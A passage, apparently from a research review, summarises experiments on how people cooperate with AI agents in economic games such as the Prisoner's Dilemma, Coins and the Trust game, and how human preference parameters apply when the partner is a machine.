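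Keeping commitments can also be enough to get people to cooperate with a machine as they do with a person. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a Prisoner's Dilemma in which about 60–80% of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether it was a person or an AI. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which cooperative agents also kept their promises but did poorly. One difference is that Wang and colleagues' students met a new partner in every round, so they had no relationship to protect.

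Anwar and Georgalos, whose participants chatted with GPT-5.2, also found high cooperation. At first, it was similar to the level between people. They compared 126 new participants with 108 from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, so other differences between the two groups could hide or create a gap in cooperation.

### Which agents people choose to play with

Outside the laboratory, people can often walk away from an agent they dislike. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* using Coins, a game in which two players move around a small room picking up coins. Each player and each coin has a colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Each player is tempted to take every coin, but both do better if they keep to their own.

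The researchers trained agents by self-play. Some maximised their own reward, while others also valued the other player's. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, and the prosocial ones learned to leave the other player's coins alone. For the games with people, the researchers also made a clumsy version of each, which made half its moves at random.

In the first two studies, with 101 and 99 participants, each person played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents, rated them and said which they preferred. Participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer (friendlier and better-intentioned) and the agents without random moves as more competent. They preferred agents that had let them score more points, but their ratings of the agents predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. They tended to prefer agents they rated as warmer and, to a slight extent, less competent.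 They also preferred the selfish agent that made random moves to the one that didn't, which makes sense because a less skilful rival would take fewer of their coins.

In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each step up in rated warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while rated competence made no significant difference. The ratings fitted people's choices better (0.24, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the type of agent (0.19) or the participant's own score (0.10) did. They still helped to predict the choice after the researchers took the score into account.

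When people can leave the game, even a payoff-maximising agent has a reason not to take every coin, because it earns nothing from a person who has left. An agent trained by self-play in a game that nobody can leave has no chance to learn this.

Some participants in McKee and colleagues' studies felt guilty about taking points from the prosocial agents. One wrote that an agent had been "too nice" and that this "made me feel bad". McKee and colleagues think this conflicts with the finding that people are keen to exploit machines. Both can be true, since Americans in the Trust game reported some guilt about exploiting an AI, though less than about exploiting a person. The studies had no human partners for comparison, so they show which machines people prefer but not whether people treat machines differently from people.

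*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports a human experiment with the same limitation. Its 195 participants were told that their opponent would be a human or an artificial agent, but all of them played GPT-4, for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of Battle of the Sexes. In earlier tests against simple programs, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that had defected once, and in Battle of the Sexes it kept choosing its preferred option when the other player alternated between the two.

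GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking from the fifth round, but didn't act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. In games with people, this prompt increased coordination and raised human scores in Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but didn't change people's scores. Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human. An agent may therefore have an adequate model of its partner and still play badly because it doesn't use that model.

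How people play against a machine can depend on its label as well as its behaviour. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) found that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 402 participants depended on the gender the researchers had assigned to the AI. A single correction for all machine partners would miss such differences.

### Using human parameters against a machine

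If people care less about inequality with a machine, they may also mind less when the machine gets more than they do. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game has the average α of 0.467, thinks there is a 50% chance that a human will receive the machine's share, and ignores inequality if no human will. Their effective α is 0.23, and the lowest offer they accept falls from about 24% of the sum to about 16%. A machine that offered 24% would keep 76% when it could have kept 84%. This is a smaller mistake than trusting an American second player, which loses about a fifth of the guaranteed payoff. But the direction of the effect is a guess, since some people might resent a low offer from a machine more than one from a person.

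There is less reason to expect loss aversion to depend on the partner, because it concerns a player's own gains and losses. Estimates of it can still be wrong if the modeller misjudges what people expect. Suppose a first player in the Trust game has Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and treats the safe 30 points as the reference point. They could gain 40 or lose 30 by trusting, and will trust only if they are at least 72% sure that the second player will return the trust. If they are 75% sure of a person but 65% sure of a machine, they will trust only the person. A modeller who assumes 75% in both cases would conclude that λ is above 2.5 when the partner is a machine, although it is still 2.25.

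The error could also go the other way, because being let down by a person may hurt more than losing the same amount to a program. If so, a λ estimated from Trust games between people would partly reflect that extra hurt and be too high for games with machines. First players in both countries trusted the AI slightly more often than they trusted people, which fits this idea but is weak evidence for it.

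None of these experiments estimated λ with a machine as the partner. McKee and colleagues came closest, because their first study included losses and their second removed them by adding 2 points to every outcome. Participants' own scores predicted their preferences better in the first study, as loss aversion would suggest. But a point was worth 10 cents in the first study and 2 cents in the second, so people may instead have cared more about their scores because more money was at stake.
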